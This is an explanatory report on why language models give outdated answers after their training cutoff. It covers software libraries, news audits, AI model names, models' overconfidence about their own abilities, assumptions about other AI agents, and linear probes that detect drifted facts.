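Programmers use libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. A library's maintainers rename functions, change how they behave and eventually remove some. Before removing a function, they usually mark it as deprecated, meaning that it still works but programmers should stop using it.

The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, used to have a function called `DataFrame.append` for adding rows. Its maintainers deprecated the function in January 2022 and removed it in April 2023 in favor of `concat`. But tutorials, forum answers and public code had used `append` for years, and few people correct old tutorials. A model can therefore still generate code that uses `append`, even if its training text ends long after April 2023.

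The newest function isn't always the right one either, because many companies stay on old versions of a library to avoid breaking their programs. `DataFrame.map`, for instance, exists only from pandas 2.1 onward, so code that calls it fails on version 1.5. As with the German cases, the right answer depends on which version applies to the user.

GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can write code for a specific version of a library. It has 328 Python problems and runs the model's code to see whether it works. The leading commercial models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems without extra help. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to the failure rate in late 2026. Some failures may also have come from ordinary programming mistakes rather than outdated calls.

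Outdated answers are easier to catch in software than in medicine or law, because many of them fail as soon as someone runs the code. A call to `append` in a current version of pandas stops the program with an error that names the missing function. A coding agent that runs its own code can read the error, check the documentation for the installed version and correct the call.

Changes that don't cause an error are more troublesome. In 2019 the maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, raised the default number of decision trees in one of its most popular methods from 10 to 100. The same line of code runs under both versions but gives different results. A model that still describes the old default would mislead the user, who would see no error message.

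### News and public affairs

Chatbots sometimes deny major events that happened after their cutoffs, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Nicolás Maduro. More often, they describe an outdated situation as current.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found many outdated answers in a large audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The German broadcaster DW found higher rates, 53% and 29%.

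Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after he died and Leo XIV succeeded him. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

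The 20% figure also covers invented quotations and misread articles, so it is better read as an upper limit on serious errors caused by outdated information than as an estimate of them. It is also old, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It analyzed the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but the models sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom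 as if they applied everywhere, a mistake that newer training text wouldn't necessarily fix.

### Telling old knowledge from bad sources

When a chatbot can search, an outdated answer may come from its weights or from the pages it found. The sources it cites often help show which. Copilot generated an answer for the BBC that described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The error came from presenting an old article as current news, so newer training text might not have prevented it.

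Stored knowledge is the better explanation for an outdated answer when the cited page contains the right one. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed he was already in office. Copilot probably mixed stored knowledge with newer information it had retrieved when it named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

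Some denials have neither cause. Gemini told two broadcasters that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had arrived at the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned eight days and stayed more than nine months. The training text of the Gemini model in use ran to January 2025, so it probably included reports about them. The model seems to have misread a question about the past as a claim about the present.

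Fact-checkers' error counts mostly concern problems other than outdated knowledge. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. Most involved fake or mislabeled pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated photo of a damaged Ryanair window. Grok was probably relying on outdated knowledge when it stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He took office in January 2026, and Grok 4's stated cutoff is November 2024. Google objected that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims.

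Search can correct old knowledge only if it finds good pages and the model uses them properly. In a joint test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, chatbots debunked most of the false stories from China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, found that models fact-checked poorly from stored knowledge and remained weak with web search. Giving them selected, high-quality evidence helped more than using a smarter model.

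A model can overlook a correct source when its context also contains others. In one TempoMed-Bench failure, the model found the right guideline, but a web search added more documents to its context and it chose the wrong answer. Overall, adding search tools changed GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by between −3 and +6 percentage points, depending on the tool.

The most direct way to find the cause of an outdated answer is to ask the same question with and without search, as Prior and colleagues did. If the model gives the same outdated answer both times, its stored knowledge is the likely source. If the error appears only with search, it comes from the retrieved pages or from how the model used them.

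### Where old answers last longest and cost most

When an answer changes before the cutoff, medicine, law, software and news differ in how quickly the amount of text with the new answer catches up with the amount with the old one. Suppose people write 100 pages a year about a legal rule that stood for ten years, and the legislature changes it six months before the cutoff. The training text then has 1,000 pages with the old rule and about 50 with the new one. When a new pope takes office, by contrast, the world's press writes about him within hours. If the change comes after the cutoff, the training text contains only the old answer, whatever the field.

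Old answers therefore probably last longest in software and law, where people leave old material online and a function or section may keep its name or number after it changes. The difference between Covid-19 and other guidelines suggests that medicine varies by subject. No study has compared the four fields with the same models and the same kind of question, so this ranking rests mainly on how people write about each field.

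The harm an error does depends on whether anyone notices it in time. A removed function usually delays a programmer by a few minutes. Naming the wrong pope is embarrassing, but most readers can catch the mistake. Information about voting is an exception within the news. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) describes work on the 2024 European election in which researchers found answers that would have invalidated the vote of anyone who followed them. The researchers traced some of the problems to outdated data and others to inconsistencies between languages.

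Legal errors can be expensive and hard to spot. In one of the German cases, an auditor's mistake in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss, so applying the wrong version changes the amount the auditor owes by €200,000. The tenant who objected by email could lose their home.

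Medical errors can have the worst consequences, because a patient may not recover from the wrong treatment. A doctor who knows the current guideline may catch an outdated recommendation before it does any harm. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a blood test has no such check, and an outdated limit for a normal result looks just as official as the current one.

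## Outdated beliefs about AI and about other AI agents

A language model's training text ends months before the model's release, so it covers only the developer's earlier models. The release makes the new model the developer's newest, so what the model learned about the developer's newest model is out of date from that day. If asked, it can at best name an older one, unless the developer has supplied the new name in post-training or in the system prompt.

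Other facts about AI expire almost as fast. If a company's newest model kept that position for 75 days on average, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate of change would be about 4.9 per year, and the share of drifted answers after a lag of six months would be

1 − e^(−4.9 × 0.5) ≈ 91%.

For offices that people hold for four years, 12% of the answers would be out of date. One gap between releases is a weak basis for an average, but even if the average gap were six months, 63% of the answers about releases would be out of date.

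Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff also matters more for AI than for most subjects. A model that knows little about the last six months of German tenancy law before its cutoff has usually missed nothing, but in AI those months may include a new generation of models. The plentiful text from earlier years describes much weaker systems.

### Four statements that expired during 2026

Claude Fable 5's training text ends in January 2026, when mathematicians did not know whether Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, the unit distance conjecture, was true. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved it and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

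The Jacobian conjecture was open too. It states that a map made of polynomials has an inverse made of polynomials whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

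The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, a measure of how long an RSA encryption key has to be, had been 829 bits since 2020. In September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). The same month, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* and the Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (both 2026).

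| True in January 2026 | False since | Source | Advice a model might give from the old statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the unit distance conjecture is true. | May | The Decoder | Spend a research year trying to prove it. |
| Nobody knows whether the Jacobian conjecture is true in three dimensions. | July at the latest | Tao | Assume that a claimed counterexample contains a mistake. |
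| The public RSA factoring record is 829 bits. | September | PostQuantum.com | Leave the last 1024-bit keys until next year's budget. |
| No AI has won the Metaculus Cup. | September | AFP, Hindustan Times | Hire human forecasters and ignore the machines. |

Newer models are only slightly more up to date. The training text of GPT-6.2 Astra ends in May 2026 and that of Claude Fable 5.2 in June. Both may include the unit distance result, but it falls in the last months before their cutoffs, which are thinly covered. Neither extends to September. Fable 5.2's text also ends before July, when Tao described a discovery that an earlier Fable model helped make.

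The advice about RSA keys could do the most damage. A careful model would recommend replacing 1024-bit keys anyway, but a record that had not changed in six years suggests that replacing them isn't urgent. After his result, Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of data-center chips could now break such keys.

All four old statements also underrate AI. A model that names the wrong prime minister of Portugal is no less likely to name the right one for Canada, but mistakes about AI tend to go in the same direction. A model could therefore draw a general conclusion from them, such as that AI does not solve famous open problems, and apply it to questions that none of the four statements covers.

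A model can check some of these changes for itself. If a user pastes in the Jacobian counterexample, the model can compute the determinant and confirm that two different points map to the same place, which rules out an inverse. It can't check who won a forecasting contest this way, so it has to rely on a document.

### Names that came out after the cutoff

In June 2025, a programmer switched a product from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and BugBot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, flagged the new name as an error. According to the programmer's forum post, *FALSE BUG*, the review stated that "Claude 4" did not exist and that calls to the model would fail. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 on 22 May, according to Pęzik and colleagues' list of release dates. Accepting the correction would have put the older model back into the product.

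The programmer guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and that its instructions did not include the date. That would explain why BugBot didn't recognize the name, but it doesn't justify concluding that the name was invalid. A model that allows for the months since its cutoff should expect unfamiliar product names, and could ask the programmer to check this one. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

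Models also misname themselves. In *Claude replies it is 3.5 / 3.7 / 4*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user had told Claude Sonnet 4 to begin every reply with its own name. By the user's rough count, it named Claude 3.7 Sonnet half the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time and the correct model 10% of the time. Cursor's logs listed Sonnet 4 for every request.

Some users suspected that Cursor was supplying an older model than the one they had chosen. A reply in *WTH, Bad Cursor! Wrong Model is Provided* gives a simpler explanation, which is that Claude 4's training data included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model without a system prompt has no knowledge of itself. The dates fit this explanation, since Sonnet 4's training text ends in March 2025, one month after Sonnet 3.7 was released and two months before Sonnet 4 was.

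A model's answer about its identity is poor evidence of which model is running, even when the answer is right. The answer reflects the training text if the model has no instructions, and the instructions if they contain a name. A dishonest supplier could put any name in them.

An outdated model recommendation is harder to notice than a wrong name at the top of a reply. OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) announced on 28 May that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on 27 June and that o3, an older reasoning model, would follow on 26 August. In December, an assistant with a January cutoff could still tell a ChatGPT subscriber to choose o3 in the model settings. A programmer might still be able to use o3, because the announcement did not affect OpenAI's service for developers.

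Release notes for Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic (2026), list Sonnet 5 as the new default model for several subscription types in mid-2026 and give a promotional price valid until 31 August. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5. By September, a model that had learned both facts from the July notes would have had an expired price and a recommendation that needed checking.

### Do models underrate themselves?

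Experiments on practical tasks mostly show that models overrate their own abilities. GPT-5, however, underrates its knowledge of economic facts, which fits the common claim that models underrate themselves because their training text describes weaker predecessors.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Overconfidence declined steadily with capability only among the Claude models.

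In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine paid contracts. A model earned $1 for each task it solved and lost $1 for each it failed, and it could decline any contract. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1),

so accepting makes sense when p is above one half. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that put its chances at 70% on every contract would expect to earn 40 cents each time, but would actually break even.

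The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. The models received the result of every contract they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior. After eight contracts, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

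Old training data doesn't explain these results well. Text about weaker predecessors should make a model too pessimistic, but these models were too optimistic. In the contract experiment, the models also saw a fresh record of their own failures, which only partly corrected their estimates.

Models did not reliably become more realistic as they worked either. In a third experiment, on 499 real software problems, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after each step. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), by contrast, confidence fell during the work, but it fell about as much on tasks the agents went on to solve as on those they failed, so the drop did little to predict the outcome.

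The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their first two experiments ran with hidden reasoning switched off. But newer models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026) had each model attempt long engineering tasks, read the log of its own attempt, and predict its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average prediction was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

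In *OWE-Bench*, agents could see some test cases while they worked, and their solutions did worse on the hidden ones. Where the visible and hidden cases differed by design, models predicting the results expected only 27% of the drop, even though the question had pointed out the difference. This suggests that one cause of their error was misjudging how well particular solutions would work on new cases, which more recent text about AI would probably not have corrected.

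### Estimates of how long a task takes

Some models underrate their own speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from a trivial program to a difficult text-matching engine, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimate was typically 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated the time they needed, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times.

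GPT-5 gave longer estimates for tasks that took longer, but it seems to have judged mainly by apparent difficulty. Garikaparthi selected 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder finished first, and GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of them.

Estimates were off by a factor of five to ten on six longer jobs that involved tools, such as debugging a project with several files. Estimates made after the jobs were no better. GPT-4o guessed 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes. So GPT-4o could overestimate the time for a short task and underestimate it for a long one.

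Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from text how long tasks take people, but can't observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't include which one the model is running on.

The human durations aren't necessarily outdated. A programmer may take about as long to write a sorting function now as in 2020, but that figure is wrong for a language model. Training on more recent text could teach a model that systems like it finish short tasks in seconds, which would probably reduce GPT-5's overestimates. It couldn't teach the model how fast its hardware is running at a given time. Timestamps before and after each step would provide some of the missing information, though Garikaparthi doubts they would be enough on their own.

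### Descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of their own behavior are really about themselves. One of their nine evaluations measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, but its actual rate varied between subjects.

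The researchers compared such predictions with measured behavior for 12 models and model settings from six companies. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behavior perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean they didn't track it at all.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
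| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves therefore predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and repeat it when asked about themselves. Larger models had a more accurate general picture but were not detectably better at knowing what set them apart. Asking about "you" also biased the answers, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

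Any such text is old by the time a model is in use, so outdated data may contribute to these errors, but the experiment can't show how much. If outdated data were the main cause, the descriptions should fit assistants from the training period better than today's, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

Training a model on records of its own behavior doesn't fully solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, which learned to predict the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model partly described an earlier version of itself. A self-description learned this way has a small knowledge lag, even though the data is only as old as the last round of training.

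Training can still help with narrower predictions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models could predict if an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, two models predicted no change, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622. Reinforcement learning made open-weight models better at such predictions overall. Tests across different models suggested that the trained models had learned to predict behavior better, but gave no direct evidence that they could observe the causes of their own answers.

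The origin of models' opinions about AI is just as unclear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a figure that models could have copied from published estimates or, in principle, worked out from what they know about their own capabilities. Nobody has tested which. The study suggests withholding the published estimates from training to see whether models still give the same figure. If models are only repeating what people wrote, the figure would be weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

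### What models assume about other AI agents

Agents that work with other agents also need some idea of what those agents can do. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, studied this with a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so the best reply to them is 33. The best reply to players who guess 33 is 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects opponents to reason further ahead.

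Kim ran the game with 28 models in October 2025, telling them that their opponents were humans, other AI models or AI models like themselves. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI (typically 0) than against humans (typically 20). People usually guess between 22 and 33, so 20 is a good guess against them.

Guessing 0 makes sense if the other players play perfectly. That assumption suited strong models but not a mixture of old and new ones. Across all 28 models, the average guess against AI opponents was 8.6, which puts the winning number at about 5.8, so a guess of 6 would have beaten 0. Against only the 12 models that typically guessed 0 in this condition, the winning number would have been about 1.

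Old data would be expected to cause an error in the other direction. Six of the tested models had come out by mid-2024, and they guessed 21 on average, so the best reply to them would have been 14. GPT-5's training text ends in September 2024, yet its average guess against AI opponents was 0.4. It does not seem to have based its guess on the AI systems of its training period. The guess more likely came from game theory textbooks, which give 0 as the solution for perfectly rational players. Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, but the word "AI" in the prompt may have triggered the textbook answer.

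However, models sometimes say they trust human experts more than algorithms. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its ratings further.

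Then the researchers showed the models ten predictions each from a human and an algorithm, along with the results, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one as often as the algorithm. This time the models favored the algorithm, betting on it 69.9% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance. The same models had stated more trust in humans, so a single outdated belief about machines can't account for both results.

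Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the bets followed the track records much more closely. Newer training text, with more about capable AI, could explain the change in the ratings, and better reasoning could explain the change in the bets. The researchers do not say which caused the changes, because the new models differed from the old ones in both training text and reasoning.

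Even the name of an opponent can affect how a model plays. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally, so a model that contributed C points when the total was T received

(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2.

Each contributed point earned the pair 1.6 points but returned only 0.8 to the contributor. Some models were told they were playing against "another AI agent", and others were falsely told they were playing against a copy of themselves. When both players were instructed to prioritize the common good, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 fewer points per round against a supposed copy. When both were instructed to be selfish, the published averages show an increase of 2 to 3 points, although the accompanying text describes a decrease.

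Much of the effect depended on wording. When Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name, the differences for two cooperative players shrank to less than half a point, and one reversed. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have learned its reaction to its own name from reports about itself, because its training text predates its release.

None of these game and betting experiments varies the age of the training text while keeping the rest of the model the same. They show that models make different assumptions about AI counterparts than about human ones, and that these assumptions are sometimes wrong, but they don't show that old training data is the reason.

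A wrong assumption can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines games against opponents with fixed strategies. One of them, tit for tat, copies the other player's last move, so it cooperates with a player that cooperates. When a model defected, tit for tat defected in return, and as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook it for an opponent that always defects.

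In a standard version of such a game, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. Twenty rounds of mutual defection would leave each player with 20 points instead of 60. An agent that wrongly expects other agents to be unreliable could make the same mistake by withholding information from them and then treating their poor results as proof that it was right.

### An old premise in cyber defense

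On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

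The rise began after the training cutoffs of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose a small accounting firm asks one of these models in December, without giving it search access, whether monthly security updates are enough. The model may assume that attackers need skill and time and rarely target small firms. On that assumption, it could reasonably recommend monthly updates, backups and two-step login.

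A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem with this advice. If the firm updates every 30 days and a security flaw becomes public at a random point in that cycle, the firm fixes it 0 to 30 days later. If attackers take 20 days to reach the firm, they arrive before the update in a third of cases. If automation cuts this to 5 days, they arrive first in 83% of cases. Weekly updates would reduce that 83% to 29%.

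The firm would have little reason to question the answer, because the recommended measures are right and only the schedule is out of date. The assumption about attackers may not appear in the answer. The same assumption could also delay the response to an attack. If the firm's logs contain thousands of login attempts that change method throughout the night, a model working from the assumption that attacks on small firms are slow and simple might attribute them to a faulty program.

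Telling the model only that AI-assisted attacks are increasing could lead to a different mistake, such as recommending an expensive AI defense product while the firm's remote-access software still lacks last month's update. The agency's warning supports a smaller change in the advice, which is to take the same basic precautions but install updates sooner.

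## Whether a model can tell that a remembered fact has expired

A model's confidence in an answer depends only on its weights and its context. When Leo XIV succeeded Francis as pope in May 2025, the weights and context of a model already in use without access to search did not change. The model gave Francis's name the same probability as the day before when asked who was pope.

Confidence can at best estimate whether an answer was right at the cutoff. To estimate whether it is still right, the model has to multiply that figure by the chance that the fact has lasted. With the constant-rate formula for drifted facts, this gives

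P(right now) ≈ c · e^(−rL),

where c is the confidence, r is the rate at which facts of that kind change each year, and L is the knowledge lag in years. Suppose a model is 98% confident about both the capital of France and the coach of a football club. If coaches last 18 months on average, then after one year the chance that the coach's name is right has fallen to 50%, while the capital is still at 98%.

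A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even about facts that don't change. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Confidence in stale answers

Elbadry and colleagues measured how sure models are of outdated answers. They put their 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners to six open models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. One measure of uncertainty was entropy,

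H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over every token w that could come next. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. The models were therefore somewhat less certain of stale answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The models were more confident in about 31% of stale answers than in the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers on average, from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5.

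Asking a model the same question several times doesn't help much in detecting an expired fact. A model that has firmly learned an outdated name tends to repeat it, so a method that looks for disagreement between answers rates the name as reliable.

Confidence was even worse at identifying questions whose answers had drifted. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen current one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The methods based on confidence, and existing methods that look for signs of truth or uncertainty inside the model, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

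Errors on facts that hadn't changed probably contributed to those low scores. Nearly half of Llama 2's answers were wrong even though the fact had not changed. High entropy on such a question is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't indicate that the fact has expired.

### A probe for drifted facts

Elbadry and colleagues then looked for a separate signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

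score = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, σ is the function that squeezes the sum into that range, and w and b are numbers fitted to labeled examples. Fitting them doesn't change the language model.

The researchers recorded the activations at the start of each answer and trained one probe per model to predict whether the fact had drifted. They tested each probe on held-out facts. AUROC was at least 0.94 for every model, but a probe could do well just by detecting the year in the question, because an answer can have drifted only if the question is about a time after the cutoff. When the researchers kept only questions about years at least one year past the cutoff, AUROC fell to between 0.83 (the larger Gemma) and 0.95 (Llama 2).

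Much of the advantage over older methods comes from the training labels. An established type of truth probe averaged 0.53 when trained on labels for whether statements were correct, and about 0.82 when trained on labels for drift. Another linear probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to almost 1, but Qwen 2.5 gave only 18 answers of the main stale type, so its result is uncertain.

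The direction that the drift probe uses in the models' activations is almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those two directions from the activations changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. Elbadry and colleagues conclude from this that no method based on correctness or uncertainty can detect drift.

### What the probe may be reading

A model trained only on text up to September 2022 can't have learned that Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. It could have learned of signs that a change was coming, since Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term and Shapiro was already the Democratic candidate. But it couldn't have learned from any 2022 text that a particular club would dismiss its coach in 2024.

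Unlike the model, the probe contains information from after the cutoff, because its labels came from the state of Wikidata in April 2026. It could therefore learn which kinds of question usually had a different answer by then and apply that pattern to new facts. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose half the questions are about coaches, who stay for 18 months on average, and half are about company owners, who stay for 20 years. Two years after the cutoff, 74% of the coaches and 10% of the owners have changed. A classifier that ranks every coach above every owner, with ties broken at random, would have an AUROC of 0.83, which equals the probe's lowest result.

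Even after the researchers' restriction, the year in the question can also help. For four-year offices, if half the questions are about one year after the cutoff and half are about three years after, ranking the later questions higher gives an AUROC of 0.66. Role and year together might explain much of the probe's success, but the researchers did not compare it with a classifier given only those two inputs.

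This would also explain why the drift direction is independent of confidence, since how often football clubs change coaches has little to do with how well a model recalls a particular coach.

One control tested whether the probe merely reacts to the name of a former holder. Models sometimes give an outdated name for a fact that had already changed before their cutoff, as Llama 2 did with the owner of Dynabook. In all six models, the probe's average raw score was negative for such answers and positive for stale recall, so an old name alone is not enough to produce a positive score. The probe could still be responding to the role, because owners and coaches may be unevenly represented in the two groups.

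Elbadry and colleagues compared twelve pairs of models with different cutoffs, asking both models in each pair identical questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998. The role, year and wording were the same for both models, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

However, each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels. A change in the spring of 2023 counted as drift for Llama 2 but not for Mistral, whose cutoff is a year later. Two probes that both used role and year could therefore have learned different thresholds and given different results for the same question. The experiment shows that the combination of model and probe depends on the cutoff, but not how much of that dependence comes from the model.

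Some of it could well come from the model. Mistral's training text may include a new coach's first months in the job, while Llama 2's can't. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that activations can carry traces of when a model learned something. The researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages, and a linear probe distinguished names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy. Ordinary pretraining mixes documents from many years, so the order of learning is a poor guide to a fact's date. A drift probe might still pick up some related sign of how new a name is.

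### Pushing the model along the drift direction

Elbadry and colleagues also computed the average difference in activations between stale and correct answers about heads of government, then removed or amplified that difference while the models were answering.

Removing the signal changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and between 4% and 9% of answers in three other models. These models seem to make little use of it when they choose a name.

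Amplifying it had a clearer effect, lowering the outdated name's score in all five models tested by 1.7 to 6.5 logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities). A fall of 3.5, as in Llama 2, makes a name about 33 times less likely relative to an alternative whose score stays the same. The current holder's score rose, by only 0.03 in Llama 2 but by 4.04 in the larger Gemma.

A similar shift occurred when the original answer was correct. The right name became less likely, and in three of the five models former holders became more likely. The researchers therefore think the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness itself. In their account, a model may have learned several names for an office, and the direction affects how strongly the leading name dominates the others. This plausibly explains the steering results, but the probe may detect something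 else, because the researchers found the steering direction by a different method.

The probe is best understood as estimating which facts are likely to have changed, and it has not been shown to identify which ones did. Elbadry and colleagues caution that they tested only small models, four kinds of role and clear-cut handovers, so the result may not extend to the largest models or to gradual changes such as a shift in scientific opinion. Another practical obstacle is that the labels require knowledge of what happened after the cutoff, which nobody has on the day a model's training text ends.

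### When a search is worth its cost

An estimate of risk is enough for deciding whether to search. Leaving aside any harm the search itself might do, it is worthwhile when

P(wrong now) × P(search corrects it) × harm of the error > cost of the search.

Systems can estimate the first term from words that signal time, the typical lifespan of that kind of fact, the model's uncertainty, or an internal signal such as a probe's output.

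Time words in a question make models more likely to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions drawn from news of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge ones. When a news question contained an expression such as "2025" or "latest", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time and Grok 99%, compared with 82% and 77% when it didn't.

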